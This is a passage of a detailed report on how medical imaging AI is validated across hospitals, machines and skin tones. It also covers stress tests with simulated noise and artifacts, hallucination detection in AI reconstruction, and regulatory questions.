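In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of disease type and skin tone. A network trained on skin cancers had an average accuracy of 0.62 across familiar diagnoses, but 0.21 on a collection made up mostly of eczema, infections and other non-cancerous conditions. On Daneshjou's photographs, the gap between the best and worst skin-tone groups was between 0.10 and 0.18 for the four models tested, and the darkest group did not always have the worst results.

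Skin tone may matter more than these two comparisons suggest. They used different tasks with different numbers of possible answers, and each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images. The review *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* pooled many studies and found that AUC was 0.07 lower on darker skin. Still, a company that adds photographs of dark skin to its test set but leaves out the diseases its new patients have will miss much of the drop in performance.

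Daneshjou and colleagues also retrained two of the models on their new photographs, which removed the gap. After retraining, DeepDerm's AUC was 0.72 on the lightest skin and 0.74 on the darkest. However, the retraining and test photographs came from the same clinics, so given Yang's results, it is unclear whether the improvement would hold at another hospital.

### Results that held up

The most useful study for a regulator would test an authorised product at new hospitals and compare the result with the figure in its approval file, but the public file often contains no such figure. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI that measures plaque in heart arteries, points out that clearance also does not show that current products agree with each other. Makers update their software regularly, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model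 for screen-reading* notes, so a published test may describe a version that hospitals no longer use.

Some of the largest outside tests have been in breast screening, and several had good results. In many countries two people read each mammogram, and a further review settles disagreements. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated replacing one reader with AI, using 275,900 mammograms and the readers' historical opinions. For every site and every make of machine, reading with AI was at least non-inferior to reading by two people, meaning no worse by more than a set margin. At one site with IMS Giotto machines, the share of women called back for more tests fell from 9.2% to 7.8%, while the number of cancers found barely changed (7.7 and 7.6 per 1,000 women).

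Such a simulation tests the whole team, so a good result is weak evidence about the software alone. The human reader and the final review can cancel many of the AI's false alarms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* concludes that whether AI raises or lowers recall seems to depend on the threshold and on how a programme settles disagreements, not on the algorithm.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the software alone. They ran Google's mammography system on images of 115,973 women from five British screening services and followed each woman's record for 39 months. The AI found 54.1% of the cancers diagnosed in that time, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). The result held at all five services,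 and the team saw no systematic gaps in performance by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. Google's researchers led the work, so it is not an independent test, although NHS hospitals and universities took part.

Results outside radiology are similarly mixed. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for pulmonary hypertension* reviewed models that detect high blood pressure in the lung arteries from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. One model performed about as well on outside patients (78.9% sensitivity, 73.7% specificity) as it did internally (76.6% and 74.5%). Another kept its sensitivity of 80%, and its specificity rose by ten percentage points. A third fell from 85.5% sensitivity and 83.8% specificity at the Mayo Clinic to 82.3% and 77.0% at Vanderbilt.

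### When a new machine changes how many women are flagged

The AI performed well overall in Britain, but there was a problem with one machine. Kelly and colleagues found that the AI flagged 6.3% of women whose mammograms came from an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia, and 10.9% of those imaged on the newer Selenia Dimensions. A software upgrade that changes how a machine processes images could also change the share of women flagged.

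The AI flags 630 of every 10,000 women on the older machine and 1,090 of every 10,000 on the newer one. In the whole study, about 170 women in every 10,000 had a cancer that was found within 39 months, so most of the 460 extra flags must be false alarms.

The screening service can repair this by resetting the operating threshold. It sorts the scores from the newer machine and raises the threshold until only the top 630 remain above it. This requires no diagnoses, just scores. Whether it is a complete repair depends on what the newer machine did to the order of the scores:

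- If the machine raised every score without changing the order, the AI now flags the same women as it would have on the older machine. If it used to find 92 of the 170 cancers, it still finds 92.
- If the machine also makes some tumours look more like normal tissue to the AI, healthy women take some of the 630 places. The AI might then find only 70 of the 170.

The AI flags 6.3% of women in both cases, so the service can't tell them apart without cases whose diagnosis it knows.

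Kelly and colleagues had to adjust the AI's thresholds when they ran it in the background at two London services in 2023 and 2024, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set the thresholds with images from around 2016. After two weeks the AI was flagging 11.3% of women at one service, where the first human reader flagged 3.8%, and 12.3% at the other, where the first reader flagged 5.3%. The team raised the thresholds, aiming to keep the AI within two percentage points of the human reader. The AI then flagged 6.7% of women at the first service, against the reader's 4.7%, which met the target. At the second service it still flagged 10.0%, against the reader's 4.7%.

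The AUC was 0.98 both in these weeks and in the older data, which suggests that the AI still ranked cases equally well. But the AUC counts only cancers found at the same screening visit, so a tumour that both the AI and the human readers missed would not lower it.

Thresholds can be off by much more than this. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) used three AI systems and Swedish mammograms from GE and Philips machines, and deliberately set each threshold on images that did not match the target population.

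| Threshold set on | Used on | Change in cancers found | Change in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips images | GE images | 13% to 33% fewer | 39% to 78% fewer |
| GE images | Philips images | 11% to 33% more | 63% to 442% more |
| Women aged 40–49 | Women of all screening ages | 19% to 36% more | 130% to 232% more |

Setting each threshold on the right images removes these errors but not the difference in AUC, because all three systems separated cancers from healthy breasts better on Philips images than on GE ones.

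One of the heart models in the pulmonary hypertension review also looks repairable by changing its threshold. Its sensitivity rose from 81.0% to 93.9% on outside patients while its specificity fell from 79.6% to 58.7%, roughly as expected if the threshold were set too low. Changing the threshold would not fix DeepDerm on dark skin. At its original threshold, it caught about 34 of 49 cancers on the lightest skin and 11 of 48 on the darkest. A lower threshold for dark skin would catch more, but with an AUC of 0.50, catching 70% of the cancers would mean flagging roughly 70% of the harmless lesions too.

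A model that loses accuracy at a new hospital needs retraining, but retraining may not recover much of the loss. In *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) trained four models on tissue slides from four hospitals to detect cancer that had spread. At a fifth hospital, the AUC was 7% lower on average. Retraining with images altered to imitate differences in staining and tissue preparation recovered up to 15% of the lost accuracy.

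Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues considered setting a separate threshold for each group of patients whose disease the models missed, and they see serious flaws in this approach. Each added characteristic multiplies the number of thresholds, and some combined groups have too few patients to set one reliably. How people describe their own race can vary with age and circumstances. Sometimes the only way to equalise the error rates is to deliberately make the results worse for one group. Setting a threshold for each type of machine avoids most of these difficulties, since a machine's make and model are on record and don't depend on self-description.

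### How to design an external test

When the imagined company plans an external test of its chest X-ray software, the choice of hospitals matters more than the total number of X-rays. In the British study, only 4,692 women had been imaged on the newer Hologic machine, compared with 77,840 on the older one, so an overall figure would have hidden the difference between the machines. The company should therefore choose hospitals so that every common type of machine contributes enough patients with a collapsed lung, and should include hospitals with different routines and diseases. It should also record how staff took each image. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined seven factors, including the machine's version, the X-ray exposure and the force of compression. These settings affected both AI and radiologists, according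 to AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*.

Next, the company has to choose whether to test the software on consecutive patients or selected cases. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* (Waugh, Evans and colleagues, 2023) used consecutive first-time attenders in an Australian screening programme. Consecutive cases show how many patients the software would flag in practice, and nobody can bias the selection. For a rare disease, most companies will want to add cases from the archives.

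A test set with added cases of a disease also needs healthy patients scanned on the same machines in the same years. When Schurz and colleagues tested three AI systems, the AUC of all three came out too high if the cancers were from early years and the healthy women from later ones, and too low if the years were reversed. This was mainly because the hospitals had changed their machines and software in between, so the AUC partly reflected differences in equipment rather than the AI's ability to detect cancer.

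The reference standard can change a result more than any other design choice. Google's system had a sensitivity of 91% when Kelly and colleagues counted only cancers found at the same screening visit, and 54% when they counted cancers found over 39 months. Short follow-up also favours the human readers, because the cancers found quickly are mostly the ones they noticed. In the Swedish data, the radiologists' sensitivity was 93% with one year of follow-up and 54% with three. All three AI systems looked worse than the radiologists with one year of follow-up and about equal with three.

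Expert opinion is a risky substitute for a firm diagnosis. Three dermatologists who judged Daneshjou's photographs by eye caught 72% of the cancers on the lightest skin and 59% on the darkest. A test that treated their opinions as correct would have labeled many of the cancers on dark skin as not cancer. For a collapsed lung, a CT scan from the same day is a better standard, although patients who get one may be sicker than the rest. Requiring follow-up can also skew the sample. Kelly and colleagues left out women with no later screening visit, and acknowledge that this may have removed some who are too poor to attend regularly.

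The company should name its subgroups, and the largest acceptable gap for each, before anyone sees the results. Kelly and colleagues set a margin of five percentage points in advance. Sensitivity failed to meet it in two groups: women in one of ten deprivation bands, and women of mixed ethnicity, a group with only 21 cancers. These results leave open whether the AI is worse for these women, and a report should say so instead of reporting no difference. Derek Nguyen of Duke University, quoted in Healthcare in Europe, says that the FDA does not require diverse datasets for validation. The special controls do call for results from important cohorts, but a group with 21 cancers could satisfy them.

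These precautions don't help if the model was developed using data from the test patients. Kelly and colleagues replaced every woman whose images had been used to train or test earlier versions. A companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, excluded every examination, from any year, of women whose mammograms the developer had used to set the threshold. Removing only the images the developer had used would not be enough, because two X-rays of the same person look alike. Public image collections are especially risky as test data because many developers train on them.

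The test must also use the threshold the company intends to use in the product it sells. Zech and colleagues reset their threshold on each test set to reach 95% sensitivity, and Yang and colleagues chose a new one for each collection. Resetting the threshold is reasonable for studying how models learn, but it hides the failure that the London services ran into. Daneshjou and colleagues kept the original thresholds, and so found that HAM 10000, which had the best AUC of the three models, classified most of the lesions as harmless.

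### Should every hospital run its own test?

Some of this evidence suggests that a single external test is not enough. Yang and colleagues argue that their results challenge the idea that one model can be fair in all settings, and they call for regular evaluation. Kelly and colleagues write that it is not safe to assume one threshold will work everywhere. If a model's performance depends on the machine, its software, the patients and the year, even a careful test at twelve hospitals may be a poor guide to performance at a thirteenth, or at the same twelve after an upgrade. Repeated validation at each hospital would show how well the model works there as conditions change.

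*The Case for Local AI Development* argues that imported X-ray software generalises poorly to former miners in southern Africa, many of whom have had tuberculosis or silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust. It also argues that countries should build their own software. The imagined town where residents have old tuberculosis scars has a milder version of this problem.

Hospitals can run such tests. The South Birmingham screening service ran Kheiron's mammography product, Mia, silently alongside its usual two readers for eight months, and staff reviewed the cases where the AI and the readers disagreed (*A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers*, in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024)). The human readers recalled 416 women during that time, 78 of whom had breast cancer.

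The main objection to testing at each hospital is the number of cases required, which is hardest for small hospitals to supply. In the companion British study, the developer used 10,000 cases from each centre just to set the threshold. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a useful comparison needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per subgroup. They equate this to 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but their own detection rate of 8 per 1,000 women implies about 19,000 to 25,000. Two London services found 73 cancers in two months, too few for firm conclusions about subgroups.

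A district hospital that sees 40 collapsed lungs a year can't tell from one year's cases whether the software is good or mediocre. If the software finds 36 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 77% to 96%. By the time the hospital has enough cases, the company may have released a new version. The hospitals with the most unusual patients may also have the fewest people to run a study. If a rule left validation to these hospitals, they would in practice either use the software untested or go without it.

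Timing is another difficulty. Hospitals normally test a product after it has gone on sale. If these local tests replaced the external test, the regulator would have no results from new populations to review before approval, and the first buyers' patients would be the first new population the product was tried on.

The company and the hospitals can divide the testing, because the two kinds of test need different data. Only a large study with known diagnoses can show whether the software still separates ill patients from healthy ones on each type of machine and in each major group. The company can run that study once per version, before sale. A local check of the threshold costs far less. With 2,000 recent mammograms and no diagnoses, a screening service can measure the share of women the AI flags to within about one percentage point, which is easily enough to detect a rise from 6.3% to 10.9%.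 It could repeat the check after every upgrade. The company could describe the permitted range of thresholds in its predetermined change control plan, so that a hospital adjusting the threshold would not be altering an authorised device on its own.

A local check of this kind would not detect a machine that makes tumours harder to see but leaves the share of flagged women the same. To detect this, small hospitals would have to pool their diagnosed cases. Schurz and colleagues work with a Swedish platform that does this. It holds mammograms from three regions, which researchers and hospitals can use to compare AI systems and set their thresholds. A hospital with 40 cases a year could then use several hundred from neighbours with the same machine, if their patients are similar to its own.

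## Tests that add noise and artifacts on purpose

Unlike external validation, a stress test needs no new diagnoses, because the company can add noise and artifacts to X-rays it already has. The main difficulty is making these flaws resemble the ones that occur in hospitals.

### Where flaws come from

*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulates many of the flaws in the table below, and *RobustMedSAM* (2026) uses an overlapping list. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Young, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) adds hair and ink marks on skin.

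| Type of image | Common flaws |
|---|---|
| X-ray | Grain from low exposure, scattered radiation, patterns left by the grid in front of the detector |
| CT | Grain from low dose, streaks from metal implants, false dark areas, movement |
| MRI | Uneven brightness, ghost copies of moving organs, random noise |
| Ultrasound | Speckle, shadows behind dense tissue, repeated echoes |
| Pathology slides | Stain that is too strong, too weak or the wrong shade |
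| Retinal photographs | Blur, sensor noise, file compression |
| Skin photographs | Poor lighting, shifted colours, blur, compression, hair, ink |

Grain is the easiest of these to predict. X-ray photons arrive at random, so if a detector pixel receives N photons on average, the count varies between exposures with a standard deviation of √N. This is the Poisson law. The noise relative to the signal is √N / N, or 1/√N:

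- With 10,000 photons, it is 1.0%.
- With 5,000 photons, it is 1.4%.
- With 2,500 photons, it is 2.0%.

Halving the dose raises relative noise by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, and cutting the dose to a quarter doubles the noise.

Real scanners follow this rule only roughly. Tsuchiya, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology*, scanned a dummy chest at several doses. With conventional reconstruction (the step that turns raw measurements into a picture), cutting the X-ray tube current to a sixteenth raised the noise around solid nodules 3.4-fold, where the Poisson law predicts 4-fold. With AI reconstruction, the noise rose only 1.4-fold, so a smooth picture is no longer good evidence that the scanner collected enough photons. According to *Hybrid phantom for lung CT*, newer reconstruction methods break the usual link between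 noise and dose, which makes traditional measures of image quality inadequate.

### Running a stress test

The imagined chest X-ray company should start by choosing flaws that its customers see. It could review the X-rays that hospitals rejected or repeated, and might choose grain, blur from breathing and heavy file compression.

Testers must next decide how strong to make each flaw. Cui and colleagues use the structural similarity index, which is 1 for two identical images. They strengthen each flaw until the index falls within the range set for one of five levels, from 0.90–0.98 for the mildest to 0.50–0.59 for the worst. This makes different flaws comparable, but the levels are not matched to the severity of flaws seen in hospitals.

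In *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence*, Erenstein, Krijnen and colleagues (2025) based their noise levels on X-ray dose. They X-rayed a dummy chest at 15 exposure settings, measured how the noise grew as the dose fell, and added matching noise to patients' X-rays. Even with a simulated dose cut of 75%, the similarity index stayed above 0.992. By that measure, the cut degrades images less than the mildest level in *MedFM-Robust* does, so a model could fail the benchmark and still cope with every underexposed X-ray it is given in practice.

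The company can set realistic levels from the exposure recorded in each image file. Suppose one X-ray in twenty at its customers' hospitals gets a quarter of the usual exposure or less. It then simulates half, a quarter and an eighth of the usual dose on its 1,000 test X-rays, and keeps the operating threshold at 0.5 throughout. The results might look like this:

| Simulated dose | Relative noise | Collapsed lungs found (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Answers changed (of 1,000) |
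|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.0 | 90 | 90 | – |
| Half | 1.4 | 89 | 95 | 20 |
| Quarter | 2.0 | 85 | 120 | 59 |
| Eighth | 2.8 | 70 | 200 | 170 |

As noise increases, sensitivity barely changes at first and then drops steeply. A hospital would want to know how much noise it takes for the drop to begin. The last column matters because gains and losses partly cancel in the sensitivity figure. At a quarter of the dose, the software might miss seven collapsed lungs that it found on the clean images and find two that it had missed. Nine ill patients would then get a different answer, although sensitivity would fall by only five points.

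The company should also set a pass mark before it sees any results. Suppose it promises that quarter-dose grain costs no more than 10 percentage points of sensitivity, allowing for chance. The same 100 ill patients appear in both tests, so the 95% margin of error on the 5-point loss depends mainly on the nine whose answers changed:

1.96 × √(9 − 5²/100) / 100 = 0.058, or 5.8 points

The true loss could be almost 11 points, so the software narrowly fails. With 400 ill patients and the same rates, the margin of error shrinks to 2.9 points and the upper limit of the loss is about 8, so the software passes. Using the same patients twice keeps the number needed fairly low. Comparing two separate groups of 100 would have given a margin of error of about 9 points.

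Some images are so poor that nobody should read them, as clinics have found with retinal photographs. The company should therefore include X-rays that radiologists have judged unusable, and count how many of these the software refuses and how many usable ones it refuses by mistake. Software that can refuse images may not refuse the right ones. Young and colleagues trained skin cancer models with an option to decline difficult cases, but these were no better than ordinary models at identifying the cases they would get wrong. They also declined two skin diseases absent from their training no more often than they declined melanomas.

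### Five ways to get a flawed image

| Method | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Alter a finished image | Cheap, and works at any severity | The flaw may not look like a real one |
| Add noise to the scanner's raw data | The noise goes through the scanner's normal processing | Hospitals rarely keep raw data |
| Photograph or scan the patient again | The flaws are real | X-ray and CT expose the patient to more radiation |
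| Scan a physical phantom | A real scanner, any dose, and a known answer | One body shape and artificial disease |
| Simulate the patient and the scanner | A known answer, and rare combinations on demand | Contains only the variety that the programmers put in |

*A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques in mitigating differences* used raw data from 100 lung screening scans to create nine versions of each scan without exposing patients to more radiation. The researchers added Poisson noise to the raw measurements to imitate 10% and 25% of the original dose, then reconstructed the scans at all three dose levels with a smooth, a medium and a sharp setting.

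Young and colleagues compared repeat photographs with digital alterations, using pictures that a veterans' hospital had taken for remote diagnosis. When they rotated or flipped the images or changed the brightness and contrast, the model's answer changed for 16 of 101 skin lesions (15.8%). When they used different photographs of the same lesion from the same visit, it changed for 24 of 79 (30%). Clinic staff often vary the angle and magnification, so the repeat photographs differed in more ways than the altered ones. Repeat photographs are worth collecting because the digital test alone would have missed about half of the instability. Taking them requires only a minute for skin, but Erenstein and colleagues point out that repeatedly X-raying a patient at different doses would be unethical.

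The FDA has published tools for the last two methods. M-SYNTH, listed in FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, is a set of 45,000 simulated mammograms. A program builds a digital breast of a chosen density, inserts a mass in half of the cases, and simulates X-rays passing through it at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the recommended dose. The set has 300 examples of each combination, so a developer can test, for example, whether a 5 mm mass in a dense breast can still be detected at 40% of the dose. Finding 300 such patients would take many years, and nobody could scan them at all five doses.

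M-SYNTH contains no clusters of microcalcifications, the tiny specks that can be an early sign of breast cancer, so it can't test whether a model finds them. In FDA tests on the simulated images, models trained on real mammograms generally did worse than models trained on M-SYNTH, though both showed similar trends with density and size. M-SYNTH therefore seems better for comparing conditions than for predicting a product's sensitivity in patients. In May 2026 the FDA added T-SYNTH, a set of 9,000 simulated three-dimensional breast scans that doesn't vary the dose. The FDA warns that neither set can fully replace pat
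ient data. Another FDA tool uses a physical phantom to measure how well three-dimensional mammography machines show small details, as a less burdensome alternative to reader studies.

Allyn reports that at a radiology conference, the FDA's Aldo Badano described these tools as voluntary aids for early research and development. According to the introduction to FDA's *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog*, the agency has not evaluated whether they suit any specific use, so a company that tests its product on M-SYNTH can't be sure that reviewers will accept the result.

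### Products on sale

The most useful stress tests for a regulator use products that hospitals can already buy. In *Performance Evaluation of Four Deep Learning-Based CAD Systems and Manual Reading*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested four authorised products that look for lung nodules, small growths that may be early cancers. They put artificial nodules into a dummy chest in 60 arrangements and scanned each at three doses with six processing settings, producing 1,080 sets of images. Cutting the dose by about two-thirds made little difference to detection. At the ultra-low dose, less than 3% of the standard one, the products behaved very differently.

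| Product | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity |
|---|---|---|
| InferRead CT Lung (Infervision) | 9 points lower | 23 points lower |
| uAI-ChestCare (United Imaging) | 11 points lower | 8 points lower |
| LungDoc (Shukun) | 7 points lower | No drop reported |
| syngo.via (Siemens), at reduced doses | 10 points higher | 4 points higher |

The Siemens product's performance changed least under noise, but it found only 68% of the nodules across all settings, while the other three found 92% to 95%. A regulator that looked only at the change would have ranked the least sensitive product first. A 510(k) comparison on clean scans would not show how differently these products respond to noise.

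Tsuchiya and colleagues tested a Fujifilm product on eight artificial nodules, each scanned three times in each of four places. At the lowest dose with conventional reconstruction, the software found none of the 96, while two radiologists could see 62.5% of them. The images were so noisy that the software failed to identify the lungs and so did not search them. It also raised no false alarms, down from three or four per scan, so a test that counted only false alarms would have given it a perfect score. To a doctor, the output would have looked like that of a healthy patient. Software should withhold its result in this situation.

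Reconstructing the same scans with AI raised detection to 65.6% of all nodules, or 75% of those large enough for the product to target. The radiologists in this study knew where the nodules were, so their figures are inflated. Chen's four radiologists did not know, and on ordinary CT images they found 72%, fewer than three of the four products found. In its roadmap, *Prostate MRI quality improvement*, a European working group takes the view that diagnostic AI often depends on good images more than human readers do, but also says that the effect of image quality on such AI needs more research. The two lung studies don't settle whether AI is more dependent on image quality than radiologists are.

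Phantoms have no scars, emphysema or breathing, so the same products would probably do worse on patients at the same doses. In a study of real screening scans, *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, switching the reconstruction from medium-soft to sharp changed how often the AI correctly picked out patients with a nodule that needed follow-up, but not its specificity. The dose stayed the same, and a hospital can change the reconstruction setting from a menu.

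### Benchmarks and research models

Researchers outside medicine have had a standard test of this kind for years. It is called ImageNet-C and consists of everyday photographs with systematic damage. The test exposed large weaknesses in leading models, but medical imaging researchers have been slower to adopt the idea, according to *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026). One medical counterpart, MediMeta-C, applies seven flaws at five strengths to chest X-rays, mammograms, and images of retinas and blood cells. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) lists the seven as two kinds of blur, two kinds of noise, brightness, contrast and pixelation, so the set does not include metal streaks or ghost images.

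*MedFM-Robust* goes further, applying 12 general types of flaw and 28 specific to medical images. Cui and colleagues used it to test models that answer questions about a picture. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, since superseded, was the most accurate on clean images, at 67%, but its accuracy fell 36 percentage points on damaged ones. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, also an older model, fell about six points from 50%. That of MedGemma, which Google adapted for medicine, fell about three points.

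Cui and colleagues also tested models that outline organs and tumours, and report that nine of the 15 most harmful flaws were specific to medicine. They conclude that general benchmarks may underestimate the risk. But the top 15 includes most of the 19 kinds of flaw used in these experiments, so the count is weaker evidence than it seems. A better argument is that a general benchmark can't reveal a weakness to metal streaks if none of its images contain them.

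Realistic noise can be almost harmless. Erenstein and colleagues trained 14 models to detect seven findings on chest X-rays. Simulating a 50% or 75% cut in radiation dose changed the AUC by less than 0.005 on average, and never by more than 0.014. The patient's position affected the models more than the dose did. One of the pneumonia models that Zech and colleagues tested lost 0.055 in AUC when it moved to another hospital, several times the largest change from the dose cuts. If most products behaved like this, a regulator with limited time should ask about performance at new hospitals before asking about noise.

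This result may not generalise, for two reasons. First, the models worked on X-rays shrunk to at most 254 by 305 pixels, and shrinking reduces grain. Averaging 100 neighbouring pixels into one cuts random noise by up to a factor of ten. Second, the researchers left out pneumothorax (collapsed lung), because 30% of a sample of those X-rays showed chest drains, which models can use as a shortcut. A collapsed lung often appears only as a thin line near the ribs, which grain can hide. The imagined company would have to run its own test at full resolution and report sensitivity at its threshold as well as the AUC.

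### AI that makes or cleans the image

The AI discussed so far reads flawed images. Other products try to remove the flaws, or fill in missing detail so that a scanner can work faster or with less radiation. Delfino and colleagues stress that such AI can't add any information about the individual patient. It fills gaps with what was typical of its training data.

Researchers added an artificial lesion to a brain MRI to show how a convincing AI image can miss disease. When the scan was four times faster than normal, the lesion showed up with both conventional and AI reconstruction. At eight times faster, it vanished from both. The conventional image was so poor that a radiologist would have distrusted it, but the AI image looked good enough for a diagnosis. The AI image also scored better on a standard measure of error than the conventional image from the slower scan, which did show the lesion.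 AI reconstruction can also add false signs of disease. Delfino and colleagues cite a 30-year-old man whose reconstructed hip scan showed cartilage damage that he didn't have.

*Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the FDA's laboratories, defines a hallucination as an error plausible enough to fool the person or program using the output, whether or not it does harm. By this definition a metal streak isn't a hallucination, because a radiologist recognises it and allows for it. An AI device could therefore make fewer serious errors than a conventional one and still leave patients worse off, if doctors notice the conventional device's errors but not the AI's.

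Another FDA team has published a way to search for these errors. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, compare the AI's image with a reference image of the same patient made from a full set of measurements:

1. Cut both images into small matching squares, 64 pixels wide in the CT tests.
2. Use a Fourier transform to separate each square into coarse, medium and fine detail.
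3. Calculate how well the two squares agree at each level of detail q.
4. Flag the square if agreement drops below a set value before reaching the level of detail that the AI ought to have restored.

The measure of agreement is the Fourier ring correlation:

FRC(q) = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² × Σ|F₂|²)

F₁ and F₂ are the Fourier transforms of the two squares, the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and each sum covers all components at level q. A value of 1 means the patterns match. Experts set the limit in step 4 from hallucinations they have already confirmed. The method works square by square because one false blood vessel hardly affects an average over the whole image.

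Kc and colleagues applied this to four MRI images of children's brains, divided into 196 squares.

| Reconstruction | Share of measurements used | Squares flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Nearly all | 2 (1%) |
| Conventional | Half | 22 (11%) |
| Conventional | A third | 60 (31%) |
| AI trained on adults | A third | 43 (22%) |

The AI made better use of the fast scan than the conventional method did, but fell far short of the full scan. The second test used a network that sharpens CT images and was trained only on images made with a smooth setting. Changing the setting nearly doubled the share of squares the method flagged, from 3.7% on smooth images to 6.5% on sharp images of the same patient. A newer network scored higher on the usual quality measures, but the method flagged more squares in its output (7.5% on the sharp images). One error made fat look like air, and radiologists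 are trained to look for even small amounts of air where it doesn't belong.

These tests were small, and all the CT test images came from one patient. The method also missed some hallucinations and flagged some harmless differences. Because it needs a full scan for comparison, a hospital can't use it on a patient who has had only the fast scan. It is suited to laboratory testing before sale, when a developer can collect full scans and discard part of the data.

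Much of the published evidence on commercial products measures image quality rather than missed disease. *Performance of Commercial Deep Learning-Based Radiation Dose Optimization Software in Pediatric Radiology* reviewed 13 papers on software that allows lower radiation doses for children. The average or median dose reductions ranged from 11% to 98%. The most common tests, each used in ten papers, measured image noise and radiologists' opinion of the images. In the liver study described earlier, the low-dose AI images had less noise and radiologists rated them higher, but readers still missed more tumours. A regulator should ask makers of such software to count missed disease at the lowest dose they advertise.

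### Random flaws and deliberate attacks

Ordinary noise has no aim, but an attacker can design an alteration to change the software's answer. The difference in effect can be enormous. Suppose the software multiplies each of a million pixels by a weight of either +w or −w and adds up the results to get a score. Now change every pixel by a tiny amount ε:

- If the changes are randomly positive or negative, they mostly cancel out, and the score moves by about √1,000,000 × εw, or 1,000εw.
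- If an attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of the weight, every change pushes the same way, and the score moves by 1,000,000εw.

The designed change is a thousand times as effective and looks no different. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows why software can tolerate visible grain yet fail on an invisible change.

Granstedt and colleagues describe how testers repeatedly adjust a small change to the input to move the output as far as possible. AI reconstruction is also sensitive to small changes. Kc and colleagues cite mathematical work by Antun and colleagues showing that this instability is not rare, and that imperceptible changes to the raw measurements can produce many different artifacts.

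A worst-case test shows that a failure is possible, but doesn't measure how often it would happen. Random noise will almost never line up with a model's million weights the way an attack does, so software that fails the test may still work on grainy X-rays. Good results on ordinary grain also don't show that the software would survive an attack. Hospitals can make attacks harder with ordinary computer security, because an attacker has to get at the image between the scanner and the software. For most products, testing for realistic flaws seems more urgent, because these flaws occur every day without anyone intending harm.

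### Whether artificial flaws predict real ones

The main objection to stress tests is that images degraded by software may bear little resemblance to real bad images. The repeat photographs of skin lesions support this objection, since real variation between photographs changed the model's answer about twice as often as digital alterations did.

Kuhn and Buettner, by contrast, offer some evidence that such tests can predict failures on outside images. Their automated auditing tool examined a prize-level melanoma model before it was tested on any outside images. Modest changes in brightness cut the model's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47, and it did worse when the lesion wasn't centred and enlarged. On outside photographs with uneven lighting and off-centre lesions, the AUC then fell by more than 15%, as the tool had predicted. But those photographs also differed in background and came from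 different hospitals, so the fall doesn't confirm that brightness was the cause. The tool's plain-language report also understated the problem, warning that the model would miss every third melanoma, when a sensitivity of 0.47 means missing more than half.

Tests on real flawed images can include too few of them to show how artifacts affect performance. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan in the Interpretation* describes an external test of stroke software in which only 17 of the patients with a stroke had artifacts on their scans. The software detected 11 of the 17 (65%), compared with 59% of strokes on clean scans. With so few patients, the true figure for flawed scans could be anywhere from 38% to 86%, and the researchers rightly decline to conclude that artifacts do no harm.

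Tests with artificial flaws are hard to do without, but failing one is stronger evidence than passing one. If adding a realistic amount of grain to X-rays makes the software miss collapsed lungs, that is a strong reason to hold the product back, because only the grain has changed. Passing is less informative because a real bad X-ray may be grainy, blurred and badly positioned at the same time. The company can check its simulation against a few dozen real pairs, such as a rejected X-ray and the repeat taken minutes later. If the software changes its answer on 6% of simulated pairs but 15% of real ones, the simulated flaws are too mild.

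### What robustness can cost

If software fails these tests, the company can retrain it on images with added noise or artifacts, but it may then perform worse on clean images. Granstedt and colleagues report that adding noise during training made AI reconstruction more stable but reduced its performance.

Better performance on clean images doesn't always mean less robustness to damaged ones. Cui and colleagues compared ways of adapting a general outlining model to medical images. Retraining the whole model gave the best results on clean images and the smallest drop on damaged ones, an average of 0.025 on an overlap scale from 0 to 1. LoRA, a cheaper method that trains only a small number of added parameters, did worse on clean images in every collection and dropped by 0.048 on damaged ones. A company that had used LoRA to save money could improve both results by retraining the whole model.

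When there is a trade-off between performance on clear and grainy images, the better choice depends on how many of a hospital's images are grainy. Suppose the original chest X-ray software finds 90% of collapsed lungs on clear X-rays and 70% on grainy ones, and the retrained version finds 88% and 82%. If 5% of the X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung are grainy, the original is better overall (89.0% against 87.7%). If 30% are grainy, the retrained version is better (86.2% against 84.0%). The two are equal when one X-ray in seven is grainy. The original could therefore suit a teaching hospital with new machines, while the retrained version could suit a rural hospital with an old one.

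## Benchmark tests for generative medical AI

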